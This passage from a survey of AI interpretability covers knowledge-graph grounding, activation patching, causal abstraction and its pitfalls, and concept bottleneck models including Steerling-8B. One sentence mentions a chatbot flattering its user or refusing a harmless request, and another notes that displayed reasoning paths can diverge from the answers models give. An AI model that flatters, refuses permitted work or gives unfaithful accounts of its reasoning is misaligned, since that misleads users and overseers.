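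When Pham and colleagues gave the model notes on which facts were most relevant, it did better on every version except the one with the missing link, where its score fell by 8 points. The remaining facts were about Paris and France, and the notes made them look like enough. A person looking at a diagram of relevant facts could just as easily miss the gap. A separate check on whether the graph supported any answer raised the model's score on this version to 67.9%, but nearly all the cut graphs contained the words "Unknown entity", which the check may have learned to detect.

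In *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering*, Canedo (2026) replaced the whole graph with one from an unrelated question. Six models, which were also allowed to use their own knowledge, scored 0.627 with the right graph and 0.231 with the wrong one, where 1 means that every answer matched. Almost all of the 0.231 came from memory, since with the wrong graph the models scored 0.551 on questions they could answer without any graph and 0.006 on the others.

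Canedo also asked models to list the triples they had used, and found that about 91% of these were in the graph. This check catches invented citations, but a model could answer from memory and then cite a real triple that fits. *KG-TRACES* (2025) has a similar limitation. Its model labels each reasoning step as taken from the graph or inferred, and a second model judges whether the graph supports the step, but not whether the first model used the graph to reach it. *KGRAG-Ex* (2025) comes closer to testing this by removing parts of the path and checking whether the answer changes. Some papers offer much less evidence. *KnowPath* (2025) presents worked examples and concludes that its diagrams "significantly enhance the interpretability of the results".

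The path can also visibly lead to a different answer from the one the model gives. In *The Path Matters*, Hernandez, Diaz and colleagues (2026) had small language models search a graph and then write an answer. In one test, Qwen3 answered 70% of the questions correctly, but its best path ended at a correct answer for only 55%. For at least 15% of the questions, a reader would have seen a correct answer beside a path that didn't lead to it.

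Another design avoids much of this trouble by using the language model to choose the relations but not the answer. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a user wants a list of American directors who have worked with Best Actor Oscar winners. Their system builds one chain of relations from the award to its winners to their directors, and a second from the directors to their nationality. A database query then follows both chains and returns the names. In earlier systems, the language model might filter the directors from memory and wrongly include Tom Hooper, who is British.

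To compare systems, Liu and colleagues give each answer a weight $w$ of 1 if it came entirely from the graph, 0.5 if the model completed it from memory, and 0 if it came from memory alone. The average over $N$ questions is the Knowledge-Grounded Rate:

$$\text{KGR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} w(a_i)$$

If six answers out of ten came from the graph, two were mixed and two came from memory, the rate would be (6 + 1) / 10 = 70%, counting each mixed answer as half. On a set of complex questions, their system reached 69%, against 30% and 37% for two earlier systems that also displayed paths. When an answer comes from the query, the path faithfully shows how the system found it. It doesn't explain why the language model chose the relations in that path, which matters if the model misread the question.

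### Naming the dimensions inside a model

All these systems keep the named graph outside the language model. In 2026, Mani Doraisamy proposed replacing the model's unnamed dimensions with a graph of named ones. A dimension is one position in an activation, such as one of the 768 numbers that GPT-2 keeps for each token. If a dimension were named "is a US state" from the start, nobody would have to guess its label afterwards, and a single graph might show both facts and influences.

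Naming a number does not control what it comes to represent. Training adjusts the numbers to reduce errors, so a number named "is a US state" could end up carrying other information that happens to help. Concept bottleneck models, which must decide from concepts that people have named, face the same risk. TxGNN learns a list of unnamed numbers for each node in its graph, even though every node has a name. Models of this kind are useful for filling in missing facts, but Wehner, Iliopoulou and colleagues (2026), in *From Latent to Lucid*, had to develop a separate method to explain their predictions.

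Scale is another difficulty, since even 30 million features described Claude 3.5 Haiku imperfectly, and the more abstract ones were hard to label. A model restricted to dimensions that people can name might be easier to understand but perform worse. The proposal would be convincing if such a model performed about as well as an ordinary one of the same size, and if changing a named entry, say from Texas to California, changed the answer accordingly. Without the second result, the names would be as uncertain as the labels researchers now attach to features.

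### What a graph costs and leaves out

The quality of a knowledge graph depends on the work people put into it. TxGNN's graph draws on decades of biological research, but Huang and colleagues warn that it may lack information about how infections interact with the body, and that parts may be biased or out of date. Updating a graph can also lose facts. When Perdomo-Quinteiro and colleagues moved to a newer version of their graph, they found that some nodes and edges had disappeared, so they had to merge the two versions. Even a complete graph may be unreadable in places. In Freebase, an older public graph, some entries have only a code where a person's name should be.

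These gaps limit which questions a system can answer, but more money and labour would narrow them. A harder limit is that much of what people want explained about a language model is its behaviour, not its factual claims. No triple explains why a chatbot flattered its user, took a cold tone with a grieving person or refused a harmless request. A company could add its rules to the graph, such as (malware, is, forbidden), but this would show only that the rules allowed a refusal, not that they caused it.

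The hiring model has the same problem, even though its decision involves many facts. A graph could record that the role requires five years' experience and that the applicant has three, but neither triple would show that the model had rejected her for her postcode.

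## Explaining behaviour with causal models and interventions

To show that a hiring model rejected an applicant because of her postcode, someone has to change the postcode and see whether the decision changes. The result is a causal explanation, the kind people usually give one another.

### How people explain things to each other

*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017) surveys more than 250 publications on explanation from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science. One of its main findings is that people ask why one thing happened rather than another, even when they leave the alternative unstated. Miller imagines a program that sorts pictures of spiders, beetles, bees and flies. If a user asks why it labelled a picture "spider" instead of "beetle", a good answer is that the animal has eight legs and beetles have six. Spiders and beetles also differ in their eyes and wings,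 but one difference is enough. The same answer wouldn't help a user who wondered why the program hadn't chosen "octopus", since an octopus might also count as having eight legs. That user should be told that the program has no octopus category.

People rarely expect a complete list of causes. They pick one or two, and biases affect which. Most adults can tell a child why a bouncing ball stops without tracing every earlier cause. People also find statistics unsatisfying without a cause that explains them. If the rejected applicant learned that the model turns down most people from her area, she would still want to know why it does.

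These findings support short explanations, because explanations normally leave out most causes. But whoever writes the explanation chooses the comparison, as with the bank's input scores. An employer whose model used both experience and postcode could compare the applicant with a more experienced candidate from her own street and never mention the postcode.

### Observing a value and setting it

A structural causal model is a set of equations describing how each variable gets its value from others. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, use one to show what can go wrong with counterfactual explanations. In their example, a loan applicant earns $75,000 a year and has $25,000 in the bank. The lender approves anyone whose salary plus five times their balance is at least $225,000. Her total is $200,000, so a counterfactual explanation might be that the lender would have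 approved her with a salary of $100,000 or a balance of $30,000.

But people who earn more usually save more. In the example, they save 30% of their salary:

$$X_2 := 0.3\,X_1 + U_2$$

Here $X_1$ is the salary, $X_2$ is the balance and $U_2$ is everything else that affects the balance. To work out what a raise would do for this applicant, Karimi and colleagues' method first calculates her $U_2$, which is 25,000 − 22,500 = 2,500. It then sets the salary to a new value and recalculates the balance. With a salary of $85,000, her balance would be 25,500 + 2,500 = $28,000, and her total would be 85,000 + 140,000 = $225,000. A $10,000 raise would therefore be enough, although the raise in the counterfactual explanation was $25,000.

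The sign := means that the right-hand side produces the left-hand side and not the other way round, so observing a balance is different from setting one. If the lender sees another applicant with the same $U_2$ and a balance of $30,000, it can infer that this person earns about $91,700. If the first applicant receives $5,000 from an aunt, her balance is also $30,000, but she still earns $75,000. Researchers write the second case as $do(X_2 := 30{,}000)$, which replaces the equation for the balance with a fixed number and leaves the salary unchanged.

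*Trading places*, an essay in The Transmitter on neuroscience and machine learning, gives a medical example of the same difference. The drug L-DOPA relieves Parkinson's disease and can cause headaches, so a program might use headaches to predict which patients are improving. But treating the headaches with a painkiller should not change the Parkinson's symptoms.

Counterfactual advice can also fail completely. In a second example from Karimi and colleagues, farmers who want a better rice harvest are told to plant on higher ground. But in the example, the temperature falls by about 1°C for every 100 metres of elevation, which could cancel the benefit.

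A causal model can prevent these mistakes, but only if someone knows the equations. Karimi and colleagues assume that the equations are fully known and that no hidden factor affects several variables at once. A lender knows its own rule but not what the loan applicant would do with a raise, so part of its advice would be a guess, even if she could follow it and check the arithmetic. If she spent the whole raise, a salary of $85,000 would bring her total to only $85,000 + $125,000 = $210,000, and the lender would refuse her again.

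### Changing one activation

Researchers have the equations of a neural network but lack meaningful variables. The network is a structural causal model in which each activation results from earlier ones, and anyone with the weights can set any activation to any value. In activation patching, the new value comes from another run of the model.

Lincroft and colleagues demonstrate it on Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a language model with public weights. It takes three runs:

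1. The model reads "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and continues with "Paris". The program saves the activations.
2. The model reads "The Colosseum is in the city of" and continues with "Rome".
3. The model reads the Colosseum prompt again. At layer 20, the program replaces the activation at "um", the last token of "Colosseum", with the one it saved at "Tower". The model now continues with "Paris".

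In the notation of the loan example, the third run applies $do(h_{\text{um}} := h_{\text{Tower}})$, where $h$ is the activation at layer 20. Because the prompts differ only in the landmark, the experiment helps to explain why the model answered "Rome" rather than "Paris", which is the kind of question Miller describes. It does not help to explain why the model answered with a city.

The patch shows that changing this one activation was enough to change the answer on this prompt. That is good evidence that the original answer depended on what was there before. Three further conclusions would be easy to draw, but the experiment does not support them:

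- **The information is stored only there.** Patching a different layer might have the same effect.
- **The same place matters for other prompts.** To find out, researchers repeat the patch across many layers, positions and pairs of prompts.
- **The activation contains "Paris".** The patch copies everything in the activation, which could include the landmark, the country or the city. Later layers might work out the city from the landmark.

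Lincroft and colleagues' tool offers a clue about what an activation contains. Using a technique called the logit lens, it can treat the activation as if it came from the last layer and list the words the model would then favour. For the activation at "Tower", "France" comes first and "Paris" third. But a word can appear in this list without affecting the answer, and information that does affect the answer may not appear. Patching the same activation into "The Colosseum is in the country of" would be more informative. If the model then answered "France", the activation would have to contain more than the name of a city.

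A patch that changes nothing is harder to interpret. The relevant information might be elsewhere, or the prompts might be badly chosen. A researcher would revise the experiment, but Lincroft and colleagues warn that a learner cannot tell this result from a broken tool.

### Testing a whole procedure

One patch tests one place in a network, but an explanation usually describes a procedure with several steps. Correct answers alone cannot show that the network follows those steps. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) therefore distinguishes an explanation that produces the same outputs as a model from one whose steps match what happens inside it.

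Causal abstraction tests a proposed account of the steps a network takes to reach its answer. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, explain it with a network that adds three numbers, $x$, $y$ and $z$. The researchers first propose a simple causal model, such as one that adds $x$ and $y$, then adds $z$ to the result. Next they guess which activation in the network holds the subtotal $x + y$. Finally they replace the subtotal in the causal model, and that activation in the network, with their values from another input, and compare the answers.

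Suppose the network is adding 1, 2 and 3. In the causal model, the researchers replace the subtotal, 1 + 2, with the subtotal from another sum, 4 + 5 + 6. The new subtotal is 4 + 5 = 9, so the causal model's answer becomes 9 + 3 = 12. The researchers then swap the matching activations in the network. If the network also gives 12, it passes this test.

This swap is weak evidence, though. Each number in the second sum is 3 higher than its counterpart in the first, so replacing any two numbers in the first sum with their counterparts gives 12. A source with uneven differences, such as 4 + 7 + 9, would show which two were replaced.

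| What the activation holds | Answer after a swap from 4 + 5 + 6 | Answer after a swap from 4 + 7 + 9 |
|---|---|---|
| $x + y$ | 12 | 14 |
| $x + z$ | 12 | 15 |
| $y + z$ | 12 | 17 |

Researchers therefore try many swaps and report the share on which the network and the causal model agree, which they call interchange intervention accuracy:

$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\bigl[N(b_i \leftarrow s_i) = C(b_i \leftarrow s_i)\bigr]$$

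Here $b_i$ is the input the network is processing, $s_i$ is the input that supplies the replacement, and $N$ and $C$ are the answers of the network and the causal model after the swap. The bracket is 1 when the answers agree and 0 otherwise, so 90 agreements in 100 swaps give a score of 0.9. According to *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021), a causal model with a score of 1 provides "a clear window into the network itself".

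The test can also rule explanations out. Geiger and colleagues tried it on two networks that classified whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The sentences contained many words such as "every", "no" and "not every". One network got 88% of the answers right, and its activations partly matched a logical procedure that compares the sentences phrase by phrase. The other got 46% right and showed no such match.

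### Several explanations can pass

More than one explanation can get a perfect score, which makes the score less reassuring. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) checked this on networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network computed "exclusive or", which means answering yes when exactly one of two inputs is on. There are many ways to do this. One is to check that at least one input is on and then that they are not both on. Another is to check whether only the first input is on, then whether only the second is.

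The researchers tested two candidate procedures on this network and found 159 ways of matching them to its activations that passed every swap. These included matches for both procedures, so the test could not show which one the network used. They also worked in the other direction, looking first for parts of the network that could do the whole task alone. They found 85, with an average of about 536 consistent interpretations each.

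Fewer than 2% of the many small networks tested had exactly one valid match between a procedure and the activations. Larger networks generally had more matches. Training on several tasks at once reduced the number of matches but did not solve the problem.

These networks are tiny, and a language model trained on vast amounts of text might allow fewer rival explanations. Méloux and colleagues accept this but think anyone who expects the problem to disappear at larger scales should show why. They found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a somewhat larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones.

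Whether this matters depends on what the explanation is for. An engineer who wants to predict or control a network may accept any explanation that lets them do so. Méloux and colleagues note that people generally prefer a single coherent account, and a member of the public who reads one will probably assume it is the only one. If several explanations passed the same tests, a company could publish the one that sounded best without falsifying any test results.

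### When the mapping does the work

Researchers can rarely match a step to a single neuron, because a network may spread a subtotal over many neurons. Instead, they often train a mapping that rewrites the network's activations in new coordinates. They swap one or more of these coordinates and convert the result back. A more flexible mapping makes a match easier to find.

In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that any network can be matched to any procedure if there is no limit on how flexible the mapping between them can be. The proof assumes, among other things, that no layer loses information about the input and that the network can do the task. The proof shows that a perfect mapping exists, but not that researchers could find it from limited data or that it would work on new inputs.

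Their experiments suggest that the danger is real anyway. They used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the next word should be "Juana". The proposed procedure is to find the repeated name and answer with the other one. With a flexible mapping, which was itself a neural network, untrained language models with random weights matched this procedure on 100% of swaps. These models could not do the task, so they did not contain the procedure.

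When the mapping was linear, meaning that it could only combine coordinates in fixed proportions, the largest model Sutter and colleagues studied came close to a perfect score only after full training. Using linear mappings therefore seems a sensible precaution, but it assumes that models store information in a similarly simple form, and Sutter and colleagues cite growing evidence that models sometimes don't.

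Even linear mappings can mislead. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a thought experiment that starts with an ordinary English model that writes "the man is" and "the woman is". A neuron is added that records the subject's gender but connects to nothing, so it cannot affect the model's behaviour. A swap can still make gender appear to control the verb, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. In this example, the new neuron is −1 for "man" and +1 for "woman". A second number, which the model does use, is −0.5 for both, and the model writes "are" whenever that number is above zero.

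| | Gender neuron (unused) | Verb number (used) | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Man" | −1 | −0.5 | is |
| "Woman" | +1 | −0.5 | is |
| "Man" after the swap | 0 | +0.5 | are |

The mapping combines the two numbers into one, the position along the diagonal between them. "Woman" is further along this diagonal than "man". Moving "man" to the same position adds 1 to both numbers, which pushes the second above zero, and the model outputs "the man are". Gender seems to have changed the verb, although the model never uses gender to choose the verb. Sutter, Yao and colleagues found similar false features in real language models, in tasks on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition. They conclude that matching a procedure under intervention is necessary for a faithful explanation but not sufficient.

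### The right answer by the wrong route

An intervention can also activate parts of a network that ordinary text never activates. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) added hidden pathways to four language models. Interventions could activate these pathways, but they stayed inactive on every normal test prompt, so the models' answers didn't change. Liu and Chen could then switch the pathways off to see which interventions had depended on them.

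A mapping trained on the altered models often found the hidden pathways. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", 81–100% of its successful swaps worked mainly through these pathways when they were of the kinds easiest to detect. Researchers who didn't know about the pathways could have reported these successes as evidence of how the model normally chooses a pronoun.

The problem seems much rarer in unaltered models. Liu and Chen found signs of it in at most 0.8% of successful interventions on GPT-2 and the Pythia models. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% of the successes in one test on "is" and "are" were suspicious, but that test was designed to provoke false successes by keeping the mapping away from the directions most likely to hold the real information. The low figures for the other models are not conclusive, because Liu and Chen's method can miss a pathway if every neuron stays within its normal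 range.

Researchers disagree about how serious such cases are. In a reply to an earlier demonstration, described by Méloux and colleagues, researchers argued that an explanation can still be useful if it lets people predict and change the model's behaviour. This defence is reasonable when the aim is control, but it does not help someone who wants to know why the model gave a particular answer before anyone intervened.

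The Transmitter warns neuroscientists of a related problem. If stimulating or silencing some neurons changes an animal's behaviour, researchers usually conclude that those neurons are responsible for it. In artificial networks, the same reasoning can assign a function to the wrong part. Editing weights outside the part that researchers have identified can also change a network's output. Even if layer 20 matters for "Rome", an engineer correcting a mistake about Rome might do better to edit somewhere else.

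### What a lay reader gains

People use "what if" claims in ordinary speech, so someone who has never heard of activations can understand "When researchers replaced the model's internal record of the Colosseum with its record of the Eiffel Tower, its answer changed from Rome to Paris." The sentence describes an experiment whose result could have been different. "The model recognised the landmark and recalled its city" sounds more natural but leaves out what the researchers tested.

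People can check such a claim more easily when the change was made to the model's input than when it was made inside the model. Anyone allowed to run the hiring model can alter a postcode, but patching an activation requires access to the weights, which companies often keep private. For models with public weights, Lincroft and colleagues' browser tool lets people who cannot program repeat the experiment by dragging one cell onto another, although interpreting the result takes more knowledge.

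An accuracy score is of limited use to most readers because it doesn't show where an explanation fails. A score of 0.9 could mean that the explanation fails occasionally on all kinds of input, or that it always works for 80% of inputs and only half the time for the rest (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9). *Bucketing the Good Apples* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026) proposes sorting inputs by whether the explanation fits them well, then looking for what distinguishes the two groups. The result could be put in plain words, such as "this explanation works for short sums but not for long ones", which readers could use to decide whether the explanation covers their own case.

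Researchers still have to name the variables, because the experiments don't supply names. The causal model of addition is unusually clear because everyone agrees on what $x + y$ means. Williams and colleagues point out that in other cases it is an open question what makes an internal pattern stand for cats rather than for cat-shaped things.

The name researchers give a pattern in the hiring model could matter a great deal to the rejected applicant. Suppose that replacing the pattern with the corresponding one from another CV reversed her rejection. The researchers might call it "neighbourhood" or "length of commute", because a postcode determines both. The swap would give the same result under either name, but "neighbourhood" suggests discrimination and "length of commute" suggests a practical concern. To choose between them, the researchers would need to compare CVs from different neighbourhoods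 that are equally far from the office.

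## Building named concepts into the model

Researchers have to choose between "neighbourhood" and "length of commute" because they find a pattern first and name it afterwards. They could instead choose the names before training, as in a concept bottleneck model. This kind of model first predicts the named concepts, such as "has the required licence", and then bases its decision on those predictions alone. It only partly meets Rudin's demand for readable models, because the part that processes the CV or photograph can still be a large neural network.

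### Correcting one concept

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, write the design as two functions:

$$\hat{c} = g(x), \qquad \hat{y} = f(\hat{c})$$

Here $x$ is the input, $\hat{c}$ is the list of predicted concepts and $\hat{y}$ is the output. To train $g$, someone has to label each training example with the right concepts as well as the right answer.

Suppose an employer builds a hiring model with three concepts, each scored from 0 to 1. The model multiplies each score by a weight, adds up the results and invites anyone with a total of at least 6.

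| Concept | Weight | Model's score | After the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enough relevant experience | 4 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Required licence | 3 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Has managed people | 2 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| **Total** | | **5.1** | **8.3** |

The model rejects this applicant. The recruiter notices that the experience score leaves out several years she spent in the same work under an unusual job title, and changes the score to 1. Her total rises to 8.3, and the model's output changes to an invitation. If the employer showed her the table, she could spot the mistake herself. The table is faithful to the second step, because the program did add up these numbers. It does not explain why the first step gave her 0.2 for experience.

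The second step is sometimes harder to read. Koh and colleagues built a model that grades arthritis from knee X-rays, and its second step was a small neural network. A radiologist could see that the model had detected a bone spur, and correct it if the spur was only a flaw in the image, but could not read the rule that turned bone spurs into a grade. In *Adaptive Test-Time Intervention for Concept Bottleneck Models*, Shen, Hsu and colleagues (2025) argue that designers either leave this step opaque or simplify it and lose accuracy. They instead train a set of small decision trees to imitate the opaque step. They also use the trees to choose which concepts a person should check first when there is no time to check them all.

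Correcting a concept changes the model's prediction but not the patient's condition. In Koh and colleagues' example, swelling might help a model predict severe arthritis without causing the disease, in which case reducing the swelling would not improve the joint.

*Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026) measured how much a single correction improves accuracy. In this design, the bottleneck is a written caption, and a second model classifies the image from the caption alone. The researchers took the 20 classes the model most often got wrong and added one concept to each caption. Accuracy rose by 12.2 to 13.8 points, depending on the dataset, and for flowers it rose from 60.6% to 72.8%. But the researchers took the added concept from the correct class, so they had to know the answer already. The experiment is good evidence that the classifier responds to concepts, but weaker evidence that ordinary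 users could correct it.

### Names first or patterns first

A bottleneck model is trained so that particular numbers inside it match concepts people have already named, whereas a sparse autoencoder finds patterns that people name afterwards. Koh and colleagues compared naming concepts before and after training, using photographs of birds and 112 attributes such as wing colour and beak shape. When they used a simple linear test to read these attributes from an ordinary model's activations after training, the readings were wrong 9.3% of the time, compared with 3.1–3.4% for bottleneck models. However, a bottleneck model can use only the concepts someone thought to include.

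Naming a concept before training does not guarantee that the name means the same to the reader as it does in the model. The labels for the bird photographs were unreliable, so Koh and colleagues replaced them with a majority vote for each species. If more than half the crows in the data had black wings, they labelled every crow as having black wings. The concept the model learned was closer to "belongs to a species that usually has black wings". Someone who showed it a crow with white wings might see a high score for "black wings" and conclude that the model had made a mistake, even though the score matched how it was trained. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim worry that human words misdescribe machine concepts because machines divide up the world differently, but in this case the mismatch came from a routine decision about data.

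### What leaks through the scores

Named concepts can also carry information that their names do not reveal, which researchers call concept leakage. Suppose two people send the hiring model CVs that differ only in postcode. The model gives one of them 0.9 for experience and the other 0.6, and gives both 0.9 for the licence and 0.2 for managing people. Their totals are 3.6 + 2.7 + 0.4 = 6.7 and 2.4 + 2.7 + 0.4 = 5.5, so the model invites the first and rejects the second. The table does not list postcode, so the rejected applicant would think she was turned down because of her experience.

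Training can produce this result without anyone intending it. One common method trains both steps together to minimise

$$L = L_{\text{decision}} + \lambda \, L_{\text{concepts}}$$

where the two terms measure errors in the decisions and in the concepts, and $\lambda$ sets how much the concepts matter. If the employer's past decisions favoured certain postcodes, a model can reproduce them more accurately by shifting the experience score slightly. With a small $\lambda$, the penalty for doing so is small too.

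For the birds, Koh and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.01. The resulting model misidentified 19.9% of the birds, compared with 24.0% for a model whose second step learned only from the true concept labels. The two models had similar error rates in predicting the concepts, 3.1% and 3.4%. Slightly better concept predictions may account for some of the improvement, but leakage would produce the same pattern.

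In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei and colleagues (2021) tested for leakage and showed that concept scores encode information beyond the named concepts, and that the natural remedies do not fully prevent this. One remedy is to round every score to 0 or 1. In the postcode example, both applicants would then get 4 + 3 + 0 = 7 and an invitation. But a model could still push some scores below 0.5 for people from the wrong area. An auditor is more likely to catch this than with an ordinary model, because the auditor can change only the postcode and see whether the experience score changes.

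### Accuracy and the number of concepts

Requiring a model to base its decisions on named concepts can make it less accurate, depending on how much the concepts leave out. Koh and colleagues compared a standard model, which ignored the concepts, with bottleneck models trained in three different ways. Lower numbers are better in both columns.

| Model | Error in arthritis grade | Birds misidentified |
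|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck, steps trained separately | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Bottleneck, first step then second | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Bottleneck, steps trained together | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Standard model | 0.441 | 17.5% |

The knee models lost no accuracy and may have gained a little. They used ten concepts that radiologists use to assign the grade, so little relevant information was missing. The bird models had to tell 200 species apart, and the bottleneck model with the lowest error on that task was also the most exposed to leakage.

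Adding concepts might recover some accuracy but gives people more to read. *Overlooked Factors in Concept-Based Explanations* (Ramaswamy et al., 2023) used experiments with people to set an upper limit of 32 concepts. Explanations with more concepts were much less useful in practice, although existing methods used hundreds or thousands. The 112 bird attributes far exceed this limit, unlike the ten knee concepts.

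### From classifiers to language models

Choosing concepts is much harder for a language model, which may have to write about anything. *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (Sun et al., 2025) used ChatGPT to supply concepts for narrow tasks such as sorting news stories, and reported results close to those of ordinary models. The paper also extended the design to generating text.

The start-up Guide Labs has tried to cover nearly every subject. Its chief executive, Julius Adebayo, led the experiment that scrambled image classifiers' weights to test heat maps. In February 2026, the company released an 8-billion-parameter model, which it announced in *Steerling-8B* (2026). *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company built it.

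A language model, rather than people, named the concepts. It first wrote about 500 million tags for 44 million short passages of text. A program grouped similar tags, and the language model named each group. After removing incoherent groups and merging duplicates, the researchers had 33,732 concepts, ranging from broad themes to narrow ones such as "ranked-choice ballot counting". A smaller model then labelled the training text with these concepts, but its labels often fit the text loosely. Another language model rated their relevance at an average of 2.94 on a scale from 1 to 5.

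Madsen and colleagues also tested the names on people. Nine people saw only the words most strongly associated with each of 100 concepts. They judged that the words formed a recognisable concept in 55% of responses and were incoherent in 17%. Eight people then rated possible names for 34 of the concepts. The language model's names averaged 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for names written by people and 2.72 for names borrowed from similar concepts. However, the word lists came from the labelled text, not the trained model. To check the trained model, the researchers had a language model rate how well the words each concept promotes fit its name. The average was 3.77 out of 5, so many of the matches could still be poor.

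### How much do the named concepts explain?

Steerling fills in blanks in blocks of 64 tokens, instead of always writing the next one. Just before it scores the possible tokens for a blank, it rebuilds its final activation as a sum of three parts:

$$\bar{h} = \hat{k} + \hat{u} + \varepsilon$$

The named concepts supply $\hat{k}$. About 100,000 further concepts, which the model discovered during training, supply $\hat{u}$. The residual $\varepsilon$ is whatever remains. The score $s$ for a token then splits exactly into three parts as well:

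$$s = s_{\text{named}} + s_{\text{discovered}} + s_{\text{rest}}$$

The model computes each part by multiplying $\hat{k}$, $\hat{u}$ or $\varepsilon$ entry by entry with the token's list of weights and adding up the results. The parts therefore describe the model's own calculation, an advantage over an attribution graph, which describes an imperfect substitute for the model.

At the release, Guide Labs reported that concepts accounted for over 84% of the contribution to each token. Madsen and colleagues give 87.6% for a later measurement of the base model and 89.3% for the version trained to follow instructions. But these percentages combine named and discovered concepts:

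$$\text{share} = \frac{|s_{\text{named}}| + |s_{\text{discovered}}|}{|s_{\text{named}}| + |s_{\text{discovered}}| + |s_{\text{rest}}|}$$

If the named concepts contribute 8 to a token's score, the discovered ones 1 and the residual 1, the combined share of named and discovered concepts is 90%. It is still 90% if the named concepts contribute 1 and the discovered ones 8, so readers cannot tell from the percentages how much of the output the named concepts account for. Training also pushes the discovered concepts to reproduce whatever the named ones miss, so the design should produce a high combined share even if the named concepts explain little.

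About three quarters of Steerling's concepts are discovered ones, which people can name only after the model has learned them, as with the features of a sparse autoencoder. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* repeats the objection that there is no single correct way to split up a finished model's activations. Steerling does use its discovered concepts in its own computation, but their names are still guesses.

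In a forum discussion of *Steerling-8B*, one commenter suspected that training a model to match labelled concepts could make it look interpretable without the concepts having any causal effect on its decisions. The model's scores are a sum that includes each concept's contribution, so any concept with a nonzero contribution changes them, which rules out the extreme version of this objection. But the sum doesn't rule out leakage, where a concept carries information that its name doesn't mention. Madsen and colleagues describe a "sports" concept that also carries information about gender. Its name would be misleading even if its contribution were calculated exactly. They designed the training to discourage leakage, but none of their four measures of interpretability tests for it directly.

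The sum also explains only the last step of the computation. If Steerling answered "Austin" to the question about Dallas, the list might include a concept for state capitals, but it would not show whether earlier layers had computed that Dallas is in Texas. Madsen and colleagues say they do not claim that the whole model is understandable.

Even in the last step, Steerling uses up to 32 named and 128 discovered concepts for each token, so the named ones alone can reach Ramaswamy and colleagues' limit. A short list of the strongest concepts is easier to read but can leave out most of the explanation. For example, if five concepts contributed 0.4 each and the other 155 contributed 0.02 each, the top five would add up to 2 and the rest to 3.1.

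### Steerling against ordinary models

Madsen and colleagues compared Steerling with open models of similar size released between 2023 and 2025. Guide Labs' short web summary, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), adds roughly how much computing power each model needed for training. Each of the last two columns shows the average score on a different set of benchmark tests.

| Model | Training compute | Base model | After instruction training |
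|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 1× | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | about 2× | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | about 2× | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| LLaDA 8B | about 2× | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | about 4× | 67.3 | 51.7 |
| Gemma 1 7B | about 5× | 60.4 | not given |
| LLaMA3 8B | about 16× | 60.0 | 55.4 |

Madsen and colleagues conclude that Steerling is within about 10% of the other models on average and ahead of those trained with comparable computing power. Steerling is ahead of LLaMA2 and DeepSeek, but it is behind LLaDA, which also fills in blanks, as Steerling does, and used about as much computing power as LLaMA2 and DeepSeek. LLaDA's base model leads Steerling by 10 points and its instruction-trained version by 21.

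The named concepts may not have caused this. The models differ in their data and training, and Madsen and colleagues trace some of Steerling's weaknesses to their own choices, such as including too little mathematics and code. A fairer test is to train the same model with and without concepts. Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo (2025), in *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters*, did this at three sizes and found nearly the same average accuracy on five benchmarks with and without them. Madsen and colleagues repeated the comparison with more models and found a small drop in performance that did not grow with scale. Those models were much smaller than Steerling, so applying this result to 8 billion parameters is an extrapolation, though a reasonable one.

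### Concepts as controls

*Introducing Clarity* (Plant and Guo, 2026) announced a chatbot that lets people with no training use Steerling's concepts directly. Clarity opened in June 2026 as a preview for invited users. A panel beside the conversation lists the most common concepts, and clicking on a passage shows the concepts behind it. Users can also search for a concept and amplify or suppress it. In one example, a question about African fauna produced an answer about land animals, and amplifying "Marine Sea Life" added fish.

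Prompting a model to express a concept may work as well as amplifying that concept inside the model, or better. Madsen and colleagues compared the two methods on an early version of Steerling, using 72 random concepts and a language model that scored the results from 0 to 2. Amplification expressed the concepts more strongly than prompting did (1.07 against 0.91), but the writing was much worse (0.97 against 1.59). Further training raised the scores for amplification to 1.25 for concept expression and 1.06 for writing quality.

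Suppression may be more useful, because it could prevent an output even when a user prompts for it. Plant and Guo asked for a description of a computer scientist and got one that assumed the scientist was a man. When they suppressed a concept called "Person-Role Nouns", the description became gender-neutral. Few readers would guess from the name that this concept affected gender. Plant and Guo add that people can be "more confident in this chatbot's ability to support the hiring process", but this does not follow, because a model can avoid "he" and still rank women lower. To test for that, someone would have to change the name on a CV and compare the rankings.

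Clarity also displays passages from the training data. Guide Labs introduced Steerling as a model whose output could be traced to the training data that "drove" it. Madsen and colleagues claim only that their system retrieves passages that resemble the output, not that those passages influenced it. A user who sees an answer about African wildlife beside a similar article could easily mistake the article for the answer's source, when the model might have produced the same answer without being trained on that article.

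## What tests with people have found

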